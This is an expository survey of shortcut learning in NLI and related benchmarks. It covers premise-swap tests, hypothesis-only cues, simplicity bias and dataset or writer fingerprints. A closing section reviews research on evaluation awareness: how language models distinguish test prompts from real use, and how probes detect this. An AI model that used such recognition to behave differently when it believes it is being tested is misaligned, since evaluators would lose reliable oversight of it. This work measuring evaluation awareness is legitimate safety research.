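If the new premise is "The dog barked" and the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around", a model that still predicts "entailment" is probably not using the premise. A model scores 0% if it never uses the premise and 100% if it always detects the mismatch.

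The test depends on the swapped sentences being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand. Neutral was the right label for all 50 MultiNLI pairs but only 70% of the SNLI pairs, so they left SNLI out. SNLI pairs are labeled as if both sentences describe the same photo, so swapped sentences can contradict each other. For example, a man pointing at a chalkboard can't also be hiking over rough ground.

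*Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) reports that after SNLI's premises were shuffled, one model still gave the original label 50% of the time and another 40.5%, where about 33% was expected. The excess suggests that the models relied on the hypothesis. But a general hypothesis such as "A person is outdoors" can remain true when the premise changes, so part of the excess may come from reading the new pairs correctly.

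CAT results varied widely by dataset. Fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their predictions on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but only 46.9% to 81.8% on MultiNLI. In five of the six model families, the large version was less attentive on MultiNLI than the base version, even though larger models usually score higher on the ordinary test.

The availability of cues did not reliably predict whether models used them. Where a partial-input model beat the majority-class baseline by less than ten points, full-input models mostly used the rest of the input. Where the margin was larger, the results varied. On SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, a model could do well from the question alone, yet full-input models changed about 98% of their answers when the passage changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that copies its answer from the passage can hardly give the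 same answer once that passage is gone.

A high CAT score also doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Random sentences share few words, so a model that relies on word overlap will correctly stop predicting entailment after the swap and pass CAT, even though it would fail HANS.

The most surprising result concerned GPT-3, which Elazar and colleagues did not train on the datasets but prompted with a few solved examples. They added these in sets of three, one for each label. On MultiNLI its attentiveness fell as the number of examples grew, while its ordinary accuracy improved:

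| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3's attentiveness on MultiNLI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% |
| 3 | 66.0% |
| 6 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 62.0% |

Nine examples can hardly teach a model which words tend to go with which label. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been trained on MultiNLI and memorised labels. If so, the examples could have helped it to recognise the dataset, but the experiment doesn't test this. GPT-3 might also have become less likely to answer "neutral", although attentiveness rose only to 69.3% when half the examples in the prompt were neutral. The examples made little difference in some other tests. GPT-3 stayed near 100% on RTE however many examples the prompt contained, and Flan-T5-XL, a model trained on many tasks with instructions, stayed near 99% on MultiNLI.

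### Removing one cue at a time

CAT measures whether a model uses the premise but doesn't identify which cue it uses instead. To test individual cues, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite MultiNLI pairs to remove a particular cue without changing the relation between the sentences. A program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the relation. They counted a cue as used if removing it clearly and consistently lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue.

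BERT used nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa used six. Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8. These figures are upper limits, because an edit often removed several cues at once.

The cue with the strongest statistical link to a label was a premise with a word like "every" followed by a hypothesis with a word like "never". Neither model counted as using it, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof that a strong correlation need not affect a model. But the average drop for this cue was 7.4 points, about as large as for some cues that passed. Only 1% of contradictions contained the cue, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

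They also tested words such as "superb" and "stupid" in film reviews and found that BERT used none of these cues. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so the rewritten reviews still expressed praise or contempt in other ways. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words, only that its answer didn't depend on the particular words tested, which is desirable in a sentiment classifier.

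### Large language models

General-purpose language models can do NLI without training on an NLI dataset, so they may be less likely to learn its artifacts. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether such training introduces a bias. In entailed pairs, the verb in the hypothesis tends to be more common in English than the verb in the premise. They divided a test set into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that reverse it, and scored four models before and after fine-tuning them on a set of logically valid inferences. The scores below are AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random entailed pair above a random non-entailed one.

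| Model | Fits the pattern, before → after | Reverses it, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

The models were already better at pairs that fit the pattern, and almost all the improvement from fine-tuning came on those pairs. But the verb-frequency cue, like "not" in a contradiction, is partly a fact about language that a dataset can exaggerate. Whispering entails talking, for example, and "talk" is the more common verb because it is more general.

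The broadest recent test is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They removed all the nouns from NLI pairs, which often leaves people unable to say what the label should be, and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

For example, a model that falls from 90% to 70% on a three-label task has an R of about 65, meaning it keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. Of the eight language models tested, the seven that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models.

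Memorised test items could produce the same contrast, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new ones. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write the hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known artifacts. Volunteers checked the labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the original MultiNLI labelled 65.5% of the first set correctly and 41.9% of the second, so the familiar artifacts had carried over from the crowdworkers' hypotheses to the models'.

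When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, including words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but when nouns were deleted from the new items, it kept more on the MultiNLI-style ones, as the other models did.

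These models have evidently learned the cues and use them when the sentences are damaged, but they may not depend on them when the sentences are intact. With nothing removed, they scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free items, one to five points lower than on the MultiNLI-style items. Even this small gap may not be due to the cues, since the cue-free hypotheses were also longer. However, the items were fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

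A model can also neglect the premise for reasons unrelated to dataset builders' habits. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) used random premises too, and found that language models wrongly predicted entailment more often when they judged that their training text had stated the hypothesis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar effect with yes/no questions about biomedical research. The wording of the questions revealed almost nothing about the answers, but five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.

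Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether language models rank highly on multiple-choice tests by exploiting the answer options. They paired questions that had the same two options but different right answers, so that no model could work out the answer from the options alone. The ranking of 12 models barely changed from the original test. Therefore, no model had reached a high rank mainly through the options, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if all of them had relied on the options equally.

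The evidence that models rely on artifacts is strongest for small models trained on a single crowdsourced dataset, and even those use the premise much of the time. Current language models can usually label clear, complete examples correctly without the cues, though fine-tuning can strengthen a bias they already have. We know less about what they do when a complete example contains a misleading cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested no models from Anthropic or Google, and their only OpenAI model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Repeating Srikanth and Rudinger's premise edits on newer models would test directly how they handle misleading cues.

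## Why simple cues are learned so readily

Models trained on SNLI learn giveaway words like "sleeping" even though they can also compare the two sentences, which is more reliable. Part of the reason is gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. At each step, it calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A cue that is useful by itself therefore affects the weights from the first step, while a rule whose parts are useless separately can take much longer to learn.

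### An example with three bits

Suppose each example consists of three bits, each +1 or −1. The premise bit p and the hypothesis bit h are independent coin tosses, and the label is their product, y = p × h. The third bit, w, represents a habit of the writer and matches the label two-thirds of the time, whatever p and h are.

A logistic model multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

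s = a·p + b·h + c·w

P(y = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

If all three weights start at zero, the model gives every example a probability of one half. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the average gradient for each weight is then half the average of label × bit, apart from its sign:

| Weight | Average of label × bit | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| a (premise) | Average of p × h × p, which is the average of h: 0 | 0 |
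| b (hypothesis) | Average of p × h × h, which is the average of p: 0 | 0 |
| c (habit) | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/6 |

Every step changes only the weight c, which rises to ln 2, about 0.69. At that value, the model gives a probability of 2/3 to the label that the habit indicates. Its predictions are right two times in three, and this accuracy does not improve.

This model can't learn the true rule, because no weighted sum of p and h reproduces their product. The rule is not a weak predictor. If the model received p × h as a ready-made fourth input, the gradient for that input would be 1/2, three times the habit's. But a network has to construct the product itself, and a minimal model that can do so is

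s = c·w + u·v·p·h

The gradients for u and v are now each proportional to the other weight. If both weights start at 0.01, each has a gradient of 0.005, about 1/33 of the habit's. As one weight grows, the other's gradient grows too, so learning speeds up. If each step changes a weight by a tenth of its gradient, c is about 0.48 after 50 steps and u·v is only about 0.01, so the model follows the habit whenever the habit and the rule disagree. After about 100 steps, u·v overtakes c, and from then on the model gets every example right.

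A more reliable habit delays learning of the rule because it leaves fewer errors for the rule to correct. Once the model has fully learned a habit that matches the label a fraction q of the time, the gradient for the product shrinks from 1/2 to 2q(1 − q), which is 0.44 for q = 2/3 but only 0.095 for q = 0.95. The habit also keeps some influence after the rule has taken over, since c falls towards (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, rather than zero. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports both effects in neural networks. Stronger or simpler spurious features slowed learning of the intended feature, and the networks retained the spurious features even after fully learning the intended one.

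### Easy cues against reliable ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran a similar experiment with 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits contained an easy cue that a weighted sum could extract, and the other 16 contained a hard cue that, like p × h, required combining bits. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy cue matched it from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured how much it used each cue by making the other uninformative.

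The network already relied more on the easy cue when that cue was right 80% of the time. This is a poor strategy, because the hard cue is right more often when the two disagree. But 256 examples may have been too few for the network to learn the hard cue well.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was easier to read from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The same order held in untrained networks, so an untrained network gives some indication of which cue will be easier to read after training.

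*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models, in an experiment where lack of data can't explain it. The paper treats a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. Each example in the experiment consisted of 50 numbers. The first was simple, positive for one label and negative for the other, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other 49 fell into one of seven bands with alternating labels, and the band always gave the right label.

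Networks scored 100% on the test when trained without the simple number and about 95% when it was present. Shuffling the simple number across the examples reduced their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the other numbers made no difference.

Unlike the three-bit model, these networks never switched to the better rule. They labelled between 98% and nearly 100% of the training examples correctly, more than they could have using the simple number alone, so they had presumably memorised the exceptions. That would have left few errors from which to learn the bands.

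Simplicity bias persisted even when a network could learn from one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly reliable. The network used only the simple one. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy with the photographs alone.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two competing properties in these experiments. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the three-bit example, the product is more predictive, but the habit is more available.

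To vary the two independently, they generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but larger in scale. Using a less reliable feature to some extent can be optimal, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Networks could rely on the shortcut far more than this classifier did, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear models had almost none, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce it. (The logistic model above learned only the habit because the product was beyond its reach, whereas here a linear model could extract both features.)

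Their mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer shows how the two properties trade off. If a feature has scale a, and the average example lies μ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is about 1.24 times the other's. The analysis depends on several approximations and gives little indication of how large the bias is in practice.

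A word like "nobody" is highly available because a model can use it without comparing the sentences, but its predictive power may also contribute to its availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so availability and predictive power are hard to separate outside artificial data.

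### What makes a cue easy

Geirhos and colleagues claim that networks learn the easiest solution, but this is circular unless we can tell beforehand which solution is easiest. We can do this by counting the pieces of a decision boundary or by reading features from an untrained network.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute how easily a network learns a cue to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Their network for telling stars from moons learned to classify them by position, but a convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in an image, could not have taken that shortcut. Cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share. In animals, too, which cues are easy to learn depends on the learner. They recount an experiment in which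 rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were actually smelling the paint.

"Readily learned" could mean that a cue takes few training steps, few examples or only a small model to learn. A cue can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Training steps

There is broad evidence that models learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, reviews studies in which networks first learned how the classes differ on average and only later learned more complex statistics. Language models follow a similar order. Their predictions correlate with word frequency very early in training, and they soon learn which words tend to follow which.

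The same paper also suggests that models might learn frequent patterns first, and that these patterns might usually be simple. The three-bit example can't settle whether this explanation is right, because the habit and the rule are both present in every example.

### Number of examples

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels:

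total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

A complex rule takes more bits to describe but saves bits on every example. Suppose that describing p × h takes 1,000 bits more than describing the habit. The habit leaves 0.92 bits per label unexplained and the product leaves none, so the product gives a shorter total description after about 1,090 examples. If the habit were right 95% of the time, it would leave only 0.29 bits per label, and the product would need about 3,490 examples to give the shorter description.

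Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large, with the digits' colours as an easy but unreliable cue. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But more data didn't always lead to the intended rule. When the images also had small watermarks that revealed which of several sources they came from, networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive but took many examples to learn. By analogy, a very large dataset could lead a model to learn the identifying habits of individual writers.

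More examples can also hurt if training time stays the same. In *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the label was the product of nine bits hidden among 18, a harder version of p × h. A small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, had these test accuracies, where chance is 50%:

| Training examples | After at most 10,000 steps | With steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|
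| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |

Both columns have the same step limit for 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference between them gives some idea of the chance variation. With 80,000 examples, ten times as many steps turned complete failure into a perfect score.

Paren also combined one fully reliable cue with five that were right only 60% of the time. Given 8,000 examples, neither the Transformer nor a simpler network could use the reliable cue when spread over 14 or more bits. When each weak cue occupied four or six bits, both networks failed even with the reliable cue spread over only ten. Surprisingly, the simplest weak cues, of two bits each, interfered least, perhaps because they added fewer bits to search through.

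Pretraining can make complex rules easier to learn, because the model has already learned some of what they require. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by training RoBERTa on sentences that fit a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. RoBERTa favoured the grammatical rule only after a large amount of pretraining.

Pretrained models can also learn a dataset builder's habits from very few examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers published its training data. About 250 of its 940,000 training prompts were questions that falsely credited someone with an invention, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses denied the claim. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions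 about real inventions, reduced the false denials, which is good evidence that the examples caused them.

Tülu 3 also sometimes wrote unrequested code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The word therefore predicts code, much as "sleeping" predicts contradiction.

### Model size

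It's unclear whether larger models are less prone to shortcuts. Depth increased the bias in the small networks that Hermann and colleagues trained. Paren found that one Transformer got worse after he doubled its width and its training steps and gave it 30 times as much data, although the main problem was probably that he had not increased the steps enough for the added data.

Studies disagree on whether larger language models rely less on simple cues. Parmar and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models, but in most of the model families that Elazar and colleagues tested on MultiNLI, the larger version made less use of the premise. Murray and colleagues compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the smallest overfitted most consistently, but that scale did not remove the effect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that confident errors caused by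 spurious associations persist in larger models. The results may be mixed because greater capacity helps a model learn both the intended rule and the subtler cues.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. It did not test models that reason before answering, which might behave differently because they can check an initial guess. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset containing those correlations.

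## Recognising who wrote or collected the data

Most uses of "elucidate" in Tülu 3's training data come from one coding dataset, so the word predicts code. On the regularity reading, a model learns only the link between the word and code responses. On the source reading, the model also detects when a text resembles that dataset, and can use the resemblance to predict the text's other features.

### When it pays to know the writer

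For an input x, a label y and possible writers z,

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the writers. The first factor is the probability that z wrote the example, and the second is the probability of the label if z did. If every writer uses "sleeping" in the same way, the second factor is the same for all of them and it makes no difference who wrote the example.

Suppose instead that two equally productive workers, A and B, wrote all the hypotheses containing "not", and that each of these is either a contradiction or an entailment. A's are contradictions 90% of the time, and B's are entailments 90% of the time. The best possible accuracy depends on what a model knows about the writer:

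| What the model uses | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" alone | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 50% |
| "Not" and a style cue that identifies the writer 95% of the time | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 86% |
| "Not" and the writer's name | 0.9 | 90% |

The style cue could be as small as a missing full stop. If both workers write equal numbers of each label, neither "not" nor the full stop predicts the label on its own, so counting single words would miss the pattern. A network has to combine the two cues, as it had to combine the premise and hypothesis bits in the product p × h, and will probably learn the pattern more slowly than a give-away word that all the writers share.

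Giving a model the writer's name adds 40 points if the model wasn't using style as a cue, but only 4 if it was. So if names add little in a real experiment, either the writers hardly differ or the model already recognises them from their style.

### Three datasets with known writers

Geva and colleagues knew who wrote each example in OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They ran three experiments with BERT. First, they trained it on each task with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. Then they trained it to predict the writer, choosing among the five most productive people and "other". Finally, they tested BERT on the original task with examples by writers absent from its training data, and compared the score with its score on a random split of the same size.

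| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share by the top five writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without → with writer codes | 52.2% → 56.4% | 53.6% → 55.3% | 82.9% → 84.5% |
| p-value of the gain | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.0000005 |
| F1 for recognising top writers | 0.80 (most productive writer) | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
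| Change in accuracy on groups of unseen writers | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Geva and colleagues conclude that the codes improved performance on all three datasets, but the CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant. If the codes were useless, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in eight.

For each dataset, the last row covers five groups of five people who had written relatively little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by 16.7 points on average. The largest drop, 23.3 points, is only a rough estimate because that group wrote only about 44 questions, but large drops in all five groups are hard to attribute to chance.

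The researchers also held out the examples of each of the top five writers in turn. Accuracy fell in only 7 of 15 cases and rose in the others, perhaps because some people write easier questions. To separate difficulty from familiarity, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set, replacing an equal number of others. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all the top writers of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whereas it should have changed little if their questions were simply hard.

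This rules out difficulty as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out subject matter. OpenBookQA's workers wrote each question from a given scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA's workers wrote theirs from pairs of linked concepts. If one person wrote several questions about related facts, the moved examples may have taught BERT some of the content as well as the person's phrasing. The recognition scores may also reflect both, since a classifier can identify a writer by topic.

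On MultiNLI, moving examples made almost no difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even distribution of work made the model robust. BERT can't have lacked examples to learn from, because the average MultiNLI worker wrote more than 1,000, compared with 65 for OpenBookQA. The recognition scores are low partly because F1 tends to be lower for rare classes, and 78% of the examples belonged to "other". But the workers may also have written alike in ways that matter for the label. They all answered the same three requests, and if the requests produced most of the give-away words, an unseen worker's hypotheses will contain them too. The workers were not interchangeable, since the writer codes did help on MultiNLI, but only by 1.6 points.

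### Name That Dataset

People who collect a dataset can leave traces in it even if they write none of its content. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 object recognition datasets a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

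Some of this was unsurprising, since some collections specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out just the cars from five collections, and the classifier still scored 61%, where chance was 20%. Caltech-101's cars mostly appeared from the side, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. Because of these differences, models trained to detect cars did worse on other collections, much as BERT did with unseen writers. In one set of tests, their average precision fell from 53.4% on their own collection to 27.5% on the others.

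Developers responded with much larger and more varied collections, but networks also became better at telling collections apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network to identify which of three huge collections a picture came from, using a million pictures from each. It got 84.7% of new pictures right, against 33.3% for guessing. Even a small network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. A network could then succeed only by memorising which picture belonged where, which became unworkable as the number of pictures grew.

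They also tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of what the network recognises is therefore probably where the builders got their pictures.

High accuracy doesn't show what kind of difference a classifier has found between datasets. Researchers now use the method on brain scans and licence plates, among other things. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) warns that they too readily take a high score as evidence that the datasets differ in meaning, when the classifier might have found a difference in image processing.

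Text allows a closer comparison, because some large corpora start from the same web archive and differ mainly in how their builders cleaned it. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell apart passages from three such corpora: C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. It identified the correct source for 74.8% of new passages, where chance is again 33.3%. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was 88% accurate, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers who had studied samples.

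The cues included formatting, vocabulary and content. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite both corpora and trained a new classifier on the results, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. It fell to 66.0% when they also told GPT-4o-mini to avoid line breaks and lists. Some cues come from a single decision. For example, the builders of another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, extracted text from web pages with a program that very often put blank lines between sentences, which makes their corpus especially easy to identify.

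### Test prompts and ordinary use

Large language models can also often tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from someone who wants help, even though they weren't trained to do so. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Test prompts may contain traces of how dataset builders made them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores above a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors, so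 newer models may well score higher.

The scores also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of the conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge sessions by each of the six. All six judges rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, although every session was real. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mainly because of the model's writing style rather than what its users had asked for.

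In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Its written reasoning mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, which contain questions written to test someone.

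The two studies used different material, which probably accounts for much of the gap between 0.89 and 0.97. OpenAI took its real conversations from ChatGPT and excluded its coding product, while several of the tests were coding tasks for agents. GPT-5.2 could have told those tests from real conversations by the kind of work alone. Li and colleagues included real coding sessions, which makes the kind of work a less useful clue.

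Anthropic reports a figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this figure counts only transcripts in which signs of recognition inside the model were linked to a choice the model made, so it isn't a recognition rate.

Smaller models seem to depend more on surface cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had a larger model sort the explanations. For models with fewer than five billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial-looking details, such as invented websites. For models with about 12 billion, these made up around 60% of the reasons, and about 35% were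 that the model remembered a benchmark or had inferred the prompt's purpose. However, a model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its answer.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests the role of format directly, using prompts that separate format from purpose. Half of the prompts come from tests and half from real users, and each half contains both rigid benchmark formats and free-form text. For the two unusual combinations, Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation test as free-form test prompts.

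Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to open models with at most 32 billion parameters. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models had reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts the best score was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been classifying by format, fell from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. However, the opening line of a dialogue may give no sign that it comes from a test, so no model could be expected to do very well on this set.

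If a model identifies a benchmark question by its four lettered options, it has recognised where the question probably came from, even if it has no concept of being tested. Reliance on format is therefore a weaker objection to the claim that models recognise the source of a question than to the claim that they are aware of being tested.

### What a model carries when nobody asks about the source

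Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify who wrote CommonsenseQA's questions, and Liu and He trained a network to identify which dataset a picture came from. Just as a hypothesis-only baseline shows that hypotheses contain traces of the label, these results show that the data contain traces of their source. They don't show that a model trained on another task would pick up those traces, and it might never do so.

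Liu and He partly answered this objection with a network that had learned from the pooled pictures without any labels. They froze it and trained a single linear layer on its internal features to identify each picture's collection, which gave about 78% accuracy. The features therefore contained information about the collection, although the network had not been trained to identify it. But since a 7,000-parameter network trained from scratch could reach 72.4%, almost any detailed representation of a picture may contain enough information to identify its collection. The linear layer's accuracy also does not show whether the original network used that information.

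The probes that researchers train on the internal activations of language models have the same weakness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used them on 15 models and found that the distinction between tests and real use became steadily easier to read as models grew. Devbunova then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The ordinary method contrasts benchmark questions with users' requests, while paired training uses all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

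| Prompts | Ordinary training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the conversation test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to detect benchmark formatting. Devbunova takes the success of paired training as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals it. But the second probe may instead have learned to recognise each of the four sources. For instance, all the requests in benchmark format came from the same rewriting model, so the probe could have identified them by that model's style. When Devbunova tried the paired probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing models' safety, it classified 0% of them as tests. This result fits the second explanation better, although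 these requests may contain nothing to distinguish them from real users' requests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did not train on benchmark data. They measured the average difference in a model's activations between 16 prompts of the type "You are talking to a real user" and 16 that mentioned an AI evaluator instead. At the best layer of each of six open models, this difference also separated real chats from the questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7. In the two models whose earlier versions were available, a weaker separation existed before any training to follow instructions, so learning to predict ordinary text was apparently enough to produce it.

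This is better evidence than a probe fitted to benchmark questions, but picking the best of many layers inflates the result, and several layers scored below chance. Such measures may also fail in other settings. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), directions of this kind had median scores between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks, though one reached 0.93 on one benchmark.

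A model's predictions are more direct evidence of what it uses than its activations are. Mansour and Heckel trained one small language model on each of seven web corpora and another on an equal mixture of all seven, each on the same total amount of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On DCLM-Baseline, the model trained only on that corpus scored 32.3 and the mixed model scored 33.4, although only a seventh of the mixed model's training text came from DCLM-Baseline. The models trained on the other six corpora scored between 45.4 and 57.2.

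The mixed model had no labels for the corpora, but it must have adjusted to each one fairly well. If it had predicted an average of the seven formats throughout, it would have kept mispredicting DCLM-Baseline's blank lines. It more likely used the beginning of a passage to predict the layout of the rest. That fits the source reading in a minimal sense, because the model carries information from the text that distinguishes one builder's corpus from another's. Text generated by the single-corpus models also retained features of their training data, since a classifier trained only on the original corpora could identify which model had produced it.

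The evidence from models trained on a task is weaker for individual writers. BERT was more accurate on OpenBookQA questions when it had trained on other questions by the same writer, so it had learned something specific to that writer. But suppose only one writer used "always" in wrong options. BERT could learn that "always" marks a wrong option without connecting the word to the writer's other habits, and its accuracy would still drop if that writer's questions were missing from training. The result is therefore also consistent with the regularity reading.

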